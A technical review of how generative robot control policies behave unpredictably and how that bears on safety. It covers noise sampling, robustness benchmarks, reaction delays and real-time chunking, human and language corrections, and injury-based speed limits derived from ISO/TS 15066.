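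In other cases, redrawing the noise makes almost no difference. Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies*, studied failures of π0.5, a later model in the π0 family. In one simulated case, they drew 64 noise vectors for the same observation, and all 64 motions ended about 6 cm from the target. The gripper had started no more than 6 cm from the target, so none of the motions brought it appreciably closer. In another scene, the robot was told to pick up the butter at the front, but it picked up something else with all 32 noise seeds. Failure detectors that treat disagreement among samples as a warning could miss failures like these.

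Gökmen and colleagues then estimated, for 205 recorded failures, the chance that a random noise draw would bring the gripper within 2 cm of the target. The median was about 1 in 10²². Suitable noise did exist in many of these situations. In 83 cases that another steering method had already solved, a computer search found a working noise vector every time, within 100 optimisation steps. But these vectors were typically about twice as long as ordinary draws, and random sampling would practically never produce them.

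### How far the findings can be reconciled

A policy's success rate with random noise is an average over good and bad draws. Zero noise is a single vector, and it can match that average even if other vectors do much better or much worse. Pan and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with Patil and colleagues' "golden tickets", which are noise vectors found by searching for the best ones. The tickets don't show that an ordinary policy switches between strategies.

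Reusing one vector probably also makes its effect stronger. Suppose a task takes 25 chunks, and the noise shifts the gripper sideways by 1 mm in each. With new noise for each chunk, the shifts point in random directions and partly cancel, leaving a typical error of 5 mm. If a fixed vector shifts the gripper the same way in every chunk, and the policy never corrects the error, it grows to 25 mm, enough to miss a small block. This explanation is tentative, because Patil and colleagues have no established explanation for their results.

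Small differences can also build up under ordinary sampling, because each chunk affects the next observation. *Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization* (2026) describes this loop and gives an example in which one policy sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed from the same starting scene, depending on the noise. So the samples for any single observation can form one tight cluster while complete runs end very differently. How far the runs spread depends largely on whether *a* in the error model above is below or above 1.

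Policies also differ in how much the size of the noise can change before they fail. Liu and colleagues multiplied the noise by different factors and measured success. The world-action model Cosmos3-Edge failed when the noise was more than 5% larger or smaller than normal, while DreamZero-14B kept working with noise between 0.1 and 1.2 times the normal size. When an existing steering method gave Cosmos3-Edge video noise at 0.3% of its normal size, success fell to zero. Setting the noise to zero was harmless in Pan and colleagues' tests, but it could disable a model like Cosmos3-Edge.

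For samplers that add fresh noise at every denoising step, the effect of the noise also depends on when it is added. Lakhani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Diversity Windows*, redrew the noise at one step, kept every other draw the same, and measured how much the final output changed. In two Push-T policies, later denoising shrank the effect of early noise by several orders of magnitude, so the last few draws mattered most. In a maze planner, some early changes survived at about full size or grew. The experiments did not establish why noise matters more at some steps than others, and the pattern varied so much between models that results for one are of little use in predicting another's.

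For ordinary sampling from a single observation, the evidence against the several-strategies explanation is fairly strong. Separate groups found it with different tests, and the physical humanoid showed the same pattern. But the tests cover only a few tasks, and Pan and colleagues leave open how often separate strategies remain in policies that learn many tasks, which are the kind companies mostly want to sell.

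### Changing the scene or the instruction

Robots in use meet moved objects and unfamiliar instructions much more often than researchers redraw noise for a frozen image. LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark published in 2025, tests this by altering the simulated household tasks of an older benchmark, LIBERO. Gökmen and colleagues ran four policies on it, with 800 runs for each policy and kind of change. These are the success rates in per cent without any steering:

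| Policy | Objects in new positions | Objects look different | Instruction reworded | Goal changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 26.6 | 86.5 | 96.4 | 26.0 |
| π0 | 5.0 | 79.0 | 88.1 | 21.1 |
| Fast-WAM | 0.6 | 79.2 | 81.2 | 14.6 |
| Cosmos Policy | 3.2 | 83.4 | 95.0 | 23.5 |

Pan and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of π0 that averaged 92% success on four sets of unaltered LIBERO tasks, which gives a rough baseline. Another copy, tested on altered tasks, scored about 4 points below this baseline when the instruction was reworded, 13 when the objects looked different, 71 when the goal changed and 87 when the objects moved. The two copies were trained differently, so only the large differences mean much.

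The high scores for rewording are weak evidence that the policies follow instructions. A reworded instruction describes the same task, so a policy can mostly ignore the words and still succeed by repeating a familiar motion. Gökmen and colleagues also make this point about changes in appearance. When the task requires a different motion, success drops to about a quarter or less, and the policies tend to repeat the motion that suited the training scene.

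Gökmen and colleagues showed in a small experiment how demonstrations can produce this habit. They trained a policy to move to one of two objects on a flat surface, with an instruction naming one of them. Every demonstration went to the nearer object, whichever one the instruction named, so distance was a better guide to the target than the instruction. When they then asked for the farther object, the policy headed for it correctly in only 0.3% of 300 tests, although it had reached similar places in other training scenes. Taking the best of 1,024 samples raised this to 3%.

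The physical robot made the same kind of mistake. An arm running π0.5 was asked to pick up the furthest of several cups and failed all six times. In one layout it went to a nearer cup and knocked it over, while a person who had heard the instruction would have expected it to reach for the furthest one.

The arm could often make the right movement once it was steered towards the right target. Gökmen and colleagues' steering method adds a small push towards a chosen target at every denoising step. A person can choose the target with a click, or a vision-language model can choose it. Across ten physical tasks, the method raised the score from 32% to 79%, with partial successes counted as half. The person who scored the runs knew which method was in use, which could have inflated the difference, but probably not by enough to explain it.

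Steering can also make a policy less successful. In simulation, it raised π0.5's success rate from 26.6% to 45.6% when objects had moved, but lowered it from 96.4% to 84.1% when only the wording had changed. A robot that uses steering therefore needs a good way to decide when to apply it, because a correction that helps a failing policy can disturb one that was already working.

None of the four LIBERO-PRO changes in these tests moves the camera or alters the lighting. The scores for objects that look different can't replace tests of either change, because a new camera angle or a strong shadow changes most of the image. A buyer who plans to put a robot near a window, or to remount its camera after cleaning, needs to test those changes separately.

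### What fixing the noise would achieve

Fixing the noise makes a policy repeatable only for an identical input. This repeatability helps engineers reconstruct accidents and lets them check whether a software update has changed the robot's response to old recordings.

A working robot never receives exactly the same input twice, because the camera sensor adds noise, the daylight changes, and people put objects back a few millimetres from where they were. In physical tests by Patil and colleagues, an arm using the best fixed noise vector still failed to pick up a banana in 16 of 50 attempts. The noise vector was the same every time, so the difference between success and failure had to come from the starting positions, the sensors and the arm itself.

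Fixing the noise can also make a fault permanent. Ordinary sampling draws new noise for each chunk, so a bad draw affects only one chunk and the next draw may free a stuck arm. When the policy used the vector that succeeded in only 2 of 50 block-picking attempts, it started every chunk from the same bad noise. A company that ships a robot with fixed noise therefore needs to test it with that exact vector, and again whenever it retrains the network, because a vector that works well with one network may work badly with the next. To find out how much the robot's motion will vary in use, its engineers would have to shift the objects, camera and lighting by realistic amounts and record what the robot does.

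## Measurements of reaction delay and mid-motion correction

An engineer who cannot predict a robot's exact path needs a way to correct it when it goes wrong. The policy may correct itself when a new camera image arrives, or a person may take over, give a new instruction or press a stop button. Researchers have measured how long the policy takes to react fairly well, but they have measured the person's reaction time much less often.

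### How long a policy takes to react

*FASTER* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates a policy's reaction time from two durations. The inference latency, *L*, includes the network delay if the policy runs on a remote server. The execution time, *E*, is the time the robot takes to carry out the part of each chunk that it uses.

Many robots use asynchronous inference, which means that they compute the next chunk while still carrying out the current one. Such a robot takes a new observation every *E* seconds. If a cup tips over just before an observation, the first action that takes the cup into account comes *L* later. If the cup tips over just after the observation, almost *E* passes before the next one, and the computation then takes another *L*. Events happen at random points in this cycle, so every delay between the two extremes is equally likely. A robot with stop-and-wait inference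 stands still while it computes, which lengthens the cycle to *L* + *E* and the longest delay to 2*L* + *E*:

$$\text{asynchronous:}\quad t_{\text{react}} \sim \mathcal{U}(L,\; L+E), \qquad \text{mean } L + \tfrac{1}{2}E$$
$$\text{stop-and-wait:}\quad t_{\text{react}} \sim \mathcal{U}(L,\; 2L+E), \qquad \text{mean } \tfrac{3}{2}L + \tfrac{1}{2}E$$

Asynchronous inference therefore saves only half the inference latency on average.

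*Same Path, Less Time* (Chen, 2026) uses 150 milliseconds as a typical latency for the policy π0.5 on a robot that takes 20 actions a second. If that robot carries out ten 50-millisecond actions from each chunk, *E* is 500 milliseconds. With asynchronous inference, it reacts after 150 to 650 milliseconds, or 400 on average, so an arm moving at 1 metre a second travels 15 to 65 centimetres before it responds. With stop-and-wait inference, it reacts after 150 to 800 milliseconds, or 475 on average.

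A robot that reacts later isn't always more dangerous, because it may travel less before it responds. A stop-and-wait arm doesn't move while it computes, so in this example it travels at most 50 centimetres between the event and the response. Its average is about 31 centimetres, compared with 40 for the asynchronous arm. This distance matters to someone who has just put a hand in the arm's path, whereas only the reaction time matters if a cup is rolling off the table. Slowing the asynchronous arm to 0.25 metres a second cuts the distance it travels before responding to between 4 and 16 centimetres, without changing the policy.

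These figures are optimistic. They leave out the camera's own delay and the time a heavy arm needs to brake, both of which count towards the protective separation distance in safety standards. They also give only the time until the first action that *could* take the event into account, and a policy may receive an image with a hand in it and carry on as before.

Latency depends heavily on where the policy runs. Lu and colleagues found that π0.5 took 80 milliseconds on a high-end RTX 4090 graphics card and 303 milliseconds on a cheaper RTX 4060. In *VLASH*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025) reduced this to 32 milliseconds on an RTX 4090 with optimised code and a single camera image. For the older π0, *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) lists an estimated latency of 3 milliseconds on a data-centre chip next to the robot. The estimate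 rises to 273 milliseconds when the robot reaches a similar chip through a 4G connection and a slow cloud service, so a cloud-controlled robot's reaction time can change with the phone signal.

### Why robots don't replan all the time

Carrying out fewer actions from each chunk shortens *E* and therefore the reaction time, but *E* can't go much below *L*, because the next chunk has to be ready before the current one runs out. Tang and colleagues calculate that π0.5 on a fast H100 chip takes up to 546 milliseconds to react on a stop-and-wait robot that executes half a second of motion at a time, and up to 46 milliseconds on an asynchronous robot that replans continuously. Nearly all of this improvement comes from the shorter execution horizon, since an asynchronous robot that still executed half a second at a time would need up to 523 milliseconds.

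But each switch joins two chunks that the network computed separately. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, give the example of an arm whose current chunk takes it over an obstacle and whose next chunk takes it under. The new chunk arrives seven actions after the observation it was based on, when the arm is already on its way up. Switching at once would jerk the arm downwards, and averaging the two chunks would send it towards the obstacle.

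They describe this as a jump between strategies. Such jumps can happen even if all samples for a single observation follow one strategy, because consecutive chunks come from different observations. Drawing new noise for each chunk can add smaller jumps within one strategy. Chen avoided these by computing every chunk in one step from zero noise, which raised the success rate of a small policy, SmolVLA, from 53% to 80.5% without changing the timing rules.

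Replanning too often can also leave a robot stuck. In *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) had π0.5 pick cubes from a conveyor belt. One version of the policy barely moved during the first few actions of each chunk. When it replanned early, its observations had hardly changed, so it predicted the same slow start again and never got past it. That version worked best when it executed 15 actions before replanning, while a version with less training worked best with five.

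Ideally a robot would replan only when something has happened. To decide when to replan, *React When You Need To* (2026) uses the policy's own vision network to estimate how much the scene has changed since the last inference. Li and colleagues tested a different trigger, which ends an action chunk early when sampled actions diverge. It never beat the best fixed horizon. The samples can be very similar even when an object is about to roll away, and drawing them delays the next chunk.

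### Real-time chunking

Black, Galliker and Levine's solution, real-time chunking, computes each new chunk so that it continues the old one. The method resembles inpainting, in which an image generator fills in a missing part of a picture to match the rest.

Suppose a chunk has *H* = 16 actions, the robot executes *s* = 5 before starting a new inference, and inference takes as long as *d* = 4 actions. The method then works as follows:

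1. The computer takes a new observation and starts computing while the arm continues with the old chunk. It doesn't yet know how long this will take, so it uses the longest of its recent delays as an estimate.
2. The arm will carry out the next four old actions before the new chunk is ready. The computer therefore freezes them as the first four actions of the new chunk.
3. The old chunk also contains actions for the next seven positions. These can still change, so the computer treats them as suggestions whose weight falls with time.
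4. The old chunk contains nothing for the last five positions, and the policy fills them in freely.
5. The arm switches to the new chunk at its fifth action.

The weight on the old action at position *i*, counting from zero, is

$$W_i = \begin{cases} 1 & i < d \\ c_i\,\dfrac{e^{c_i}-1}{e-1} & d \le i < H-s \\ 0 & i \ge H-s \end{cases} \qquad c_i = \frac{H-s-i}{H-s-d+1}$$

In this example, the weight is 1 for the four frozen actions, 0.71 for the next action, 0.19 three actions after that, and 0.01 at the end of the overlap.

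The weights enter the calculation at every denoising step. From the half-formed chunk *a*, the computer estimates the finished chunk, â, and compares it with the old actions *Y*. It then adds a correction to the policy's velocity *v*:

$$\hat a = a + (1-\tau)\,v, \qquad v_{\text{guided}} = v + g(\tau)\,(Y-\hat a)^{\top}\,\mathrm{diag}(W)\,\frac{\partial \hat a}{\partial a}$$

The last factor measures how changing the half-formed chunk would change the finished one, so the correction pulls the result towards the old actions in proportion to their weights. The strength *g*(τ) has an upper limit because the calculation became unstable without one. The method works with an existing diffusion or flow-matching policy without retraining.

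Black and colleagues first tested real-time chunking on 12 simulated tasks that involve throwing, catching and balancing, with 2,048 runs for each setting. It tolerated delay better than the alternatives, and it kept improving as the execution horizon got shorter. Averaging overlapping chunks did badly even without delay.

The researchers then ran π0.5 on two-armed robots doing six physical tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and making a bed. The 480 runs took 28 hours of robot time. To simulate the delays of larger models and distant servers, the researchers added 100 or 200 milliseconds of latency, which brought the total to more than 300 milliseconds. Robots using real-time chunking worked just as quickly with the added delay, while those using stop-and-wait inference slowed down steadily. The averaging methods made the arms shake so much that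 their protective stop triggered. Real-time chunking had a large advantage in the candle task, where a robot that spoils the match can't try again.

These results don't show that the robot reacts quickly to a surprise. The researchers scored completed steps and speed, and didn't test sudden changes such as a hand in front of the arm. With 300 milliseconds of latency, a robot using real-time chunking moves smoothly but still takes at least 300 milliseconds to respond to anything. The method's correction also adds a little delay, raising the model's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds.

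Training a policy to continue its earlier actions can also make it less responsive once the new image has arrived. Successive actions tend to be similar, so the network can get good training scores by copying earlier ones and making little use of the camera images. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) reports this problem in its own policy and changes the network so that only the first new actions can draw on the old ones, while later actions have to rely on the images and the instruction. Qu, Xie and colleagues (2026) also warn in *JEPA-Tuner* that a strong bias towards the previous path limits the response to change.

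### Later methods

*Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) moved the extra work into training. The network receives the first few actions of a demonstrated chunk without noise and learns to generate only the rest. The number of given actions varies at random to imitate different delays. On physical robots that built cardboard boxes and made espresso, this worked about as well as the original method and cut total latency from 135 to 108 milliseconds. In simulation, it outperformed the original method once the delay reached two actions. But the engineer must choose the range of delays before training, and the network can use only the frozen actions, not the later planned actions that loosely guide the original method.

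VLASH corrects a different mismatch, which arises because the arm keeps moving between the camera image and the arrival of the new chunk. The actions the arm will carry out in that time are already planned, so VLASH adds them up to get the arm's future position and gives that position to the policy with the current image. This can't account for a person who steps in after the image is taken, because that can't be predicted from the old chunk.

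FASTER shortens the wait for the first action. An ordinary flow-matching policy finishes all the denoising steps before the robot receives anything, although the first few actions of a chunk hardly change after the early steps. FASTER finishes the first action in one step and sends it while the computer works on the others. Lu and colleagues calculated these average reaction times, in milliseconds, from measured latencies and the shortest possible execution horizon:

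| Policy and graphics card | Stop-and-wait | Asynchronous | FASTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, RTX 4090 | 170 | 130 | 112 |
| π0.5, RTX 4060 | 622 | 470 | 372 |
| X-VLA, RTX 4090 | 237 | 180 | 78 |
| X-VLA, RTX 4060 | 799 | 600 | 229 |

Lu and colleagues report a tenfold acceleration in denoising the first action. For π0.5 on the faster card, the average reaction time falls by only 14%, because processing the images and instruction takes about 60 of the original 80 milliseconds. In that setting, FASTER would react sooner than ordinary asynchronous inference to about two-thirds of events and later to the rest, depending on when each event happened to fall in the cycle.

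Some designs split the policy so that it can compute actions without waiting for a new interpretation of the scene. *Acting While Understanding* (2026) reports that interpreting the scene takes 319 milliseconds and computing actions takes under 5. The faster part replans at every control step using the latest interpretation available, so a hazard that only the slower part can recognise will still take at least 319 milliseconds to affect the motion.

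Agouzoul compared real-time chunking, training-time conditioning and VLASH with A2C2, which adds a small network that adjusts each action using the newest image. The comparison leaves out FASTER. These are approximate success rates, in per cent, on simulated household tasks with SmolVLA:

| Method | No delay | Delay of 20 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Switching without any correction | 61 | 10–12 |
| Real-time chunking | 75 | 20 |
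| Training-time conditioning, trained for delays up to 8 | 60 | 25 |
| VLASH, trained for delays up to 16 | 57–61 | 56 |
| A2C2 | 70 | 58 |

VLASH had an unfair advantage here, because the policy received the robot's true future position from recorded data. On a separate set of fast-moving simulated tasks, training-time conditioning held up much better than it did here, so the ranking depends on the task and the chunk length. A2C2 is the most promising of the four for reacting to surprises, since its small network needs only about 7 milliseconds per correction. However, the table doesn't measure reactions, because the objects in these household tasks mostly stay still until the robot moves them, so an old image remains nearly correct.

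Tests with moving objects are more informative. Tang and colleagues served 20 table-tennis balls to a robot under each of four methods. The robot returned 11 with VLASH and none with stop-and-wait inference, plain asynchronous inference or real-time chunking. Plain asynchronous inference needs no more computation than VLASH, so its reaction time should have been about the same, but its actions did not fit the arm's position when they arrived.

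Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on their conveyor belt. Real-time chunking did as well as FASTER despite having higher latency, and ABPolicy, which fits a smooth curve through consecutive chunks, did best. The fast belt moved at only 5 centimetres a second, and a person's hand can easily move ten times as fast. On that belt, at 20 actions a second, ABPolicy succeeded in 13% of trials and FASTER in none. At 30 actions a second, success rates rose to 93% for ABPolicy and 33% for FASTER. With 15 trials per setting and adapted versions of each method, only the large differences are informative.

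### Takeover by a person

A human supervisor can notice problems that the policy misses, but needs time to notice them, decide what to do and take control. Most people take about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on. Recognising that a robot is about to do something wrong takes longer, because most of the motion leading up to the mistake looks normal.

The closest measurement of a takeover comes from an industrial bolting robot without a generative policy. In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025), an operator took 3 to 10 seconds after stopping the robot to control it effectively through a handle that transmits forces, over 20 trials. Timing started when the robot stopped, so these figures exclude the time taken to notice a fault. The operator finished the job in 19 trials. In the other, the robot collided with itself and the operator didn't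 realise.

Supervisors also wait on purpose. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), one participant left a mobile robot stuck against a wall for 10 to 20 seconds because it sometimes freed itself. Novices tended to look for obvious signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) reports similar delays in simulated driving and other tasks. Some supervisors missed the moment to intervene, some waited to see whether the policy would recover, and some took control too late to prevent a crash. Delays may get worse as policies improve, since people who rarely need to step in tend to watch less closely.

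Taking control of a moving arm can cause a jolt, because the operator's hand is rarely in the same pose as the robot's. *ROVE* (2026) cites work in which this mismatch made a robot hand jump abruptly. The system in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) shows the operator both poses before the handover, then blends from the robot's last hand command to the operator's over two seconds. This protects the hand and whatever it holds, but it is far too slow for an emergency. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025) avoids a full handover in tasks where the robot presses on something by having the operator add small corrections while the policy keeps running.

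Once a person has control, success depends mostly on the task. In *RoboRecover* (2026), an operator who took over at the point where recovery had to begin succeeded in 82% of 50 simulated scenarios. Pen spinning with a robot hand is much harder to correct. For one type of failure in *RoboPSer* (2026), two operators who had practised beforehand each failed in all 20 tests, whether they took over fully or partly.

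Using another AI model as the supervisor removes the human reaction time, but recovery remains difficult. In *Body and Soul* (2026), a general model watched a policy from Xiaomi and intervened when it judged that something was wrong. An audit of 35 failed attempts found that 11 recovered after an intervention. The supervisor also did harm. Under supervision, the policy failed 11 tasks that it had completed alone, and the supervisor had intervened in all of them. In one case, the supervisor apparently mistook slow progress for a stall and told the policy to fetch a spatula that the robot was already using to stir corn.

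A person can rescue a slow task or prevent a second mistake, but protection against a sudden collision has to come from limiting the robot's speed and force, keeping it at a distance, or using a program that alters its actions automatically.

### Correction in words

Speaking a correction is easier than operating a remote-controlled arm, but a ten-word sentence takes about four seconds to say. In that time, the robot in the earlier example would start eight new chunks. Current policies also often fail to change their motion in response to what was said.

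Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, collected 390 failed runs from three general VLAs in simulation. Another AI model watched each failure and wrote a correction of one or two sentences, such as where to grip an object. The researchers then repeated each run from the same starting point. The policies succeeded in 12.8% of the runs with the correction added to the instruction, and in 11.8% with the opposite correction. Retrying with only new random noise succeeded in 28.2%.

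The last comparison is slightly biased against language corrections, because the corrected runs reused the noise from the failed attempt. The comparison with reversed corrections doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that the policies made almost no use of the sentences' meaning. Corrections during a run didn't help either. Success was 69.4% without intervention, 68.2% when a second model intervened only after detecting a failure, and 56.5% when it gave a new instruction at every check.

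Park and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause, because one instruction usually covers a whole demonstration. The network can then use the words to identify the task and get everything else from the images. When they retrained policies with descriptions of each segment of the motion, the robot moved in the direction given in the correction in about 84% of runs, up from 53% (chance would be 50%), but task success didn't consistently improve.

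Results on physical robots are more encouraging. *RoboFAC* (2025) reports a success rate of 61.25% after four rounds of written corrections from a specially trained model, compared with 47.5% without corrections. The policy usually moved in the direction it was told but responded poorly to exact distances. A supervisor could therefore reasonably correct its direction, but couldn't count on an instruction like "three centimetres left" to keep the gripper clear of someone's fingers.

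Human corrections can also contain information that the cameras do not provide. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) describes people who noticed that a gripper was letting go too far above a surface because the robot had misjudged depth. The system uses such remarks to rewrite the robot's policy, so a VLA does not have to interpret them mid-motion. This approach is better suited to preventing a mistake from recurring than to correcting one already under way.

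### Training on recorded corrections

Engineers can record a takeover and train the next version of the policy on it. *RoboCopilot* (2025) describes the usual procedure, a human-gated form of DAgger in which the supervisor decides when to take control and when to give it back. *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (2025) applies the idea to diffusion policies. Such training can make later mistakes rarer, but it doesn't protect people near the robot during the recording.

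In *AutoIntervene* (2026), two rounds of targeted corrections raised the average success rate across seven tasks by 49.1 percentage points and required about 74% less new recording than collecting additional complete demonstrations. The system automatically returns control to the policy once the robot is back in a familiar situation. Supervisors who decide for themselves when to return control often continue too long, and the extra recording mostly repeats what the policy can already do.

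A policy learns different behavior depending on when the supervisor steps in. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that drifts off course until someone brakes just before a tree. From that recording, the policy learns to brake for trees but learns little about staying on course. In their simulations, late corrections were less effective overall than prompt ones.

*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) compared policies trained on corrections made after a mistake with policies trained on corrections made just before one. Over ten successful runs for each of 12 combinations of task and data size, the first group made 214 unnecessary recovery movements, or nearly two per run, while the second made 21. The first group had evidently learned to back off and try again even when nothing had gone wrong, which makes a robot harder for a bystander to anticipate.

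A policy still needs some examples of recovery. *RaC* (2025) recommends that the operator return the robot to a familiar position, demonstrate the correct next step, and then end the run. Collecting these examples on a robot is slow. In *EgoRecovery* (2026), operators recorded about 50 demonstrations an hour with a robot and about 500 an hour when they acted out the recovery with their own hands. With only 20 robot recoveries in the training data, increasing the number of human demonstrations from 100 to 600 raised the success rate from 52.5% to 75%.

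### Mistakes that nobody can undo

All these forms of correction work only if a better action is still available. A glass that slips off a table 75 centimetres high reaches the floor in 0.39 seconds, slightly less than the average reaction time in the worked example. Even a robot that responded instantly would have to catch the glass, which is much harder than holding on to it. A correction is useful only before the gripper opens, when there may be nothing unusual to see.

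The operator of the dexterous robot mentioned earlier can rewind it by up to five seconds, so that a correction starts from the position it held before the error grew. Rewinding moves the joints back but doesn't reverse changes to objects, such as a spill or a cut. In *Body and Soul*, two dropped objects stayed where they fell.

Falls also run away quickly. Treat a humanoid as a mass balanced 1 metre above its ankles. If it has begun to topple and nothing pushes back, its lean grows roughly as

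$$\theta(t) = \theta_0\,e^{t/0.32\ \text{s}}$$

A lean of 2 degrees becomes 7 degrees after 400 milliseconds and 15 after 650. By then the robot may need to take a large step to avoid falling, and a wall or a child may be where its foot has to land. Designers of legged robots usually assign balance to a separate controller that runs much faster than a VLA.

This is also why an emergency stop that simply cuts the power can be dangerous. Many fixed arms have brakes that lock the joints when the power goes off, so the arm stays roughly where it is, although its gripper may drop what it was holding. A standing humanoid needs motor torque to stay up, and without it the knees give way and the robot falls in well under a second, onto whatever is beside it. Locking the joints doesn't always prevent a fall, because a robot in mid-stride may be off balance in any fixed pose. In the simulated tasks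 that Black and colleagues used for real-time chunking, the robot similarly can't pause safely while it waits for the next chunk, because its motors apply forces instead of holding positions.

A walking robot may need to put its foot down and lower its body before switching off. That takes time, power and a working balance controller, and the fault that made someone press the stop button may have left the robot without one of them.

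## Injury measurements and the accident record

A humanoid that falls on a child does a different kind of harm from one that leaves a hot pan within the child's reach. Slowing the robot down is the simplest precaution, but it helps with some harms much more than others:

| Harm | What mainly decides how bad it is | Does slower motion help? |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | Speed, moving mass, body part | Yes |
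| Crushing | Motor force, and whether the person can pull away | Partly, since the motors can keep pressing |
| Cuts and punctures | Sharpness of the tool or held object | Only a little |
| Burns and spills | Temperature, and where the liquid goes | Less sloshing, but no help if the robot pours in the wrong place |
| Fall of the robot | Its weight and height | Not once it is falling |
| Damage to property | What the object can withstand | For knocks, but not for water on a laptop |

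These are accidental harms. A robot can also do harm because someone told it to, which calls for different tests.

### From pain limits to a speed limit

The best measurements are of impact and crushing. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, lists a maximum force and pressure for each region of the body. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) traces these limits largely to a study at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt.

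Pain normally starts before injury, so limits based on pain should leave some margin. Limits based on injury would be harder to set because the data come mostly from cadavers, crash-test dummies and accident reconstructions, which provide little information about bruises and other mild injuries in living people.

To turn a force limit into a speed limit, engineers treat the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. The spring represents the soft tissue. When the robot makes contact, the spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed, and at that moment the force is greatest. The energy then stored in the spring is the kinetic energy that the two masses have lost:

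$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2 = \frac{F^2}{2k}, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R\,m_H}{m_R+m_H}$$

Here *v* is the robot's speed relative to the person, *F* the peak force, *k* the stiffness of the body part, and *m_R* and *m_H* the effective masses of the robot and the body part. The reduced mass, μ, is always smaller than either of them. Putting in the permitted force and solving for *v* gives the highest permitted speed:

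$$v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{k\,\mu}}$$

Zanella and colleagues apply this to a Franka Panda, a common research arm. The specification's rule of thumb for a robot's effective mass is half its moving mass plus whatever it carries, which comes to 5.545 kg for this arm without a gripper. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce the specification's values for a face, which are 65 newtons, 75,000 newtons per metre and 4.4 kg. So

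$$\mu = \frac{5.545 \times 4.4}{5.545 + 4.4} = 2.45\ \text{kg}, \qquad v = \frac{65}{\sqrt{75{,}000 \times 2.45}} = 0.15\ \text{m/s}$$

If the person's head is against a wall, it can't recoil, so its effective mass is practically infinite. The reduced mass μ then rises to the robot's full 5.545 kg, and the permitted speed falls to 0.10 metres a second.

The arm in the earlier timing example moves at 1 metre a second. At that speed, the model gives a peak force on the face of about 430 newtons, more than six times the limit.

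The arm must already be moving slowly when it touches someone, because detecting the contact and then stopping takes too long. In the face example, the force peaks about 9 milliseconds after the first touch, long before a generative policy could respond. Even fast collision detectors that work from motor currents react too slowly to reduce the first spike in force much, according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024).

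The same calculation for other parts of the body gives these limits for the Franka arm:

| Body part | Permitted force, brief contact | Permitted force, sustained contact | Speed limit if free to recoil | Speed limit if pinned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 65 N | 0.15 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| Neck | 300 N | 150 N | 1.35 m/s | 0.28 m/s |
| Abdomen | 220 N | 110 N | 1.00 m/s | 0.47 m/s |
| Hand | 280 N | 140 N | 1.39 m/s | 0.22 m/s |

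For most of the body, the specification permits twice as much force in a brief contact (less than half a second) as in a longer one. The figure for the neck looks generous because the model treats the neck as a 1.2 kg mass that moves away easily. The separate pressure limit can require a lower speed.

Zanella and colleagues criticise how the specification handles pinned body parts. It lowers the permitted force, but its formula still assumes that the person can recoil. For a hand flat on a table, that method would permit a robot speed of 0.69 metres a second. If the hand can't move, the model gives a peak force of about 450 newtons at that speed, more than three times the limit. They recommend the stricter calculation wherever a robot could pin someone.

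### Where the speed limit stops helping

This formula is useful because it does not require predicting the robot's path. If the whole arm stays below 0.10 metres a second, contact with a blunt part of it should not exceed the force limit for the face, whatever action the policy samples.

A robot that cannot tell which part of the body it might hit has to move very slowly, because it must treat every contact as a blow to a pinned face. At 0.10 metres a second, it takes ten seconds to move a cup one metre. Zanella and colleagues calculate that the Franka arm could move more than ten times as fast near someone's arm or torso if it could tell which part it might hit. Moving faster requires cameras that reliably track people, and a tracking error can then hurt someone.

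The limits also depend on the shape of whatever touches the person. The specification's force values assume a contact area of at most about one square centimetre. For a given pressure limit, the permitted speed is proportional to the area, so a corner with a tenth of the area would cut it from 15 centimetres a second to 1.5. The model covers only blunt pressing, so engineers can't use it to calculate a safe speed for a knife. This is a problem for a general-purpose robot because its policy decides what to pick up, and a speed that passed the test with an empty gripper may be dangerous when the gripper is holding scissors.

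Nor do measurements on 100 healthy adults establish what is safe for a toddler or a frail 90-year-old. A household robot will meet both.

The calculation does not cover falls, because the arm's speed limit does not apply to a falling robot. If the centre of mass of a 30 kg humanoid drops half a metre, the fall releases about 150 joules. In the model above, an adult's abdomen can absorb about 2.4 joules in a brief contact before reaching the force limit. Much of the 150 joules would go into the floor and the robot itself, but less than 2% of it would be enough to reach that limit. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, describes fault-tolerant control as one response to falls and hardware failures.

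### Damage in simulated housework

Property damage is easier to study than injury because researchers can break simulated objects as often as they need to. But most simulators don't record damage, so a robot that slams a microwave door hard enough to crack it still scores a success.

Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, added a health score to every object in two household simulators, and to the robot. Each score starts at 100 and falls as damage accumulates. For mechanical damage, the software subtracts this amount at each time step:

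$$d = \Lambda\,\max\left(\alpha F_{\parallel} + \beta F_{\perp} - E,\; 0\right)$$

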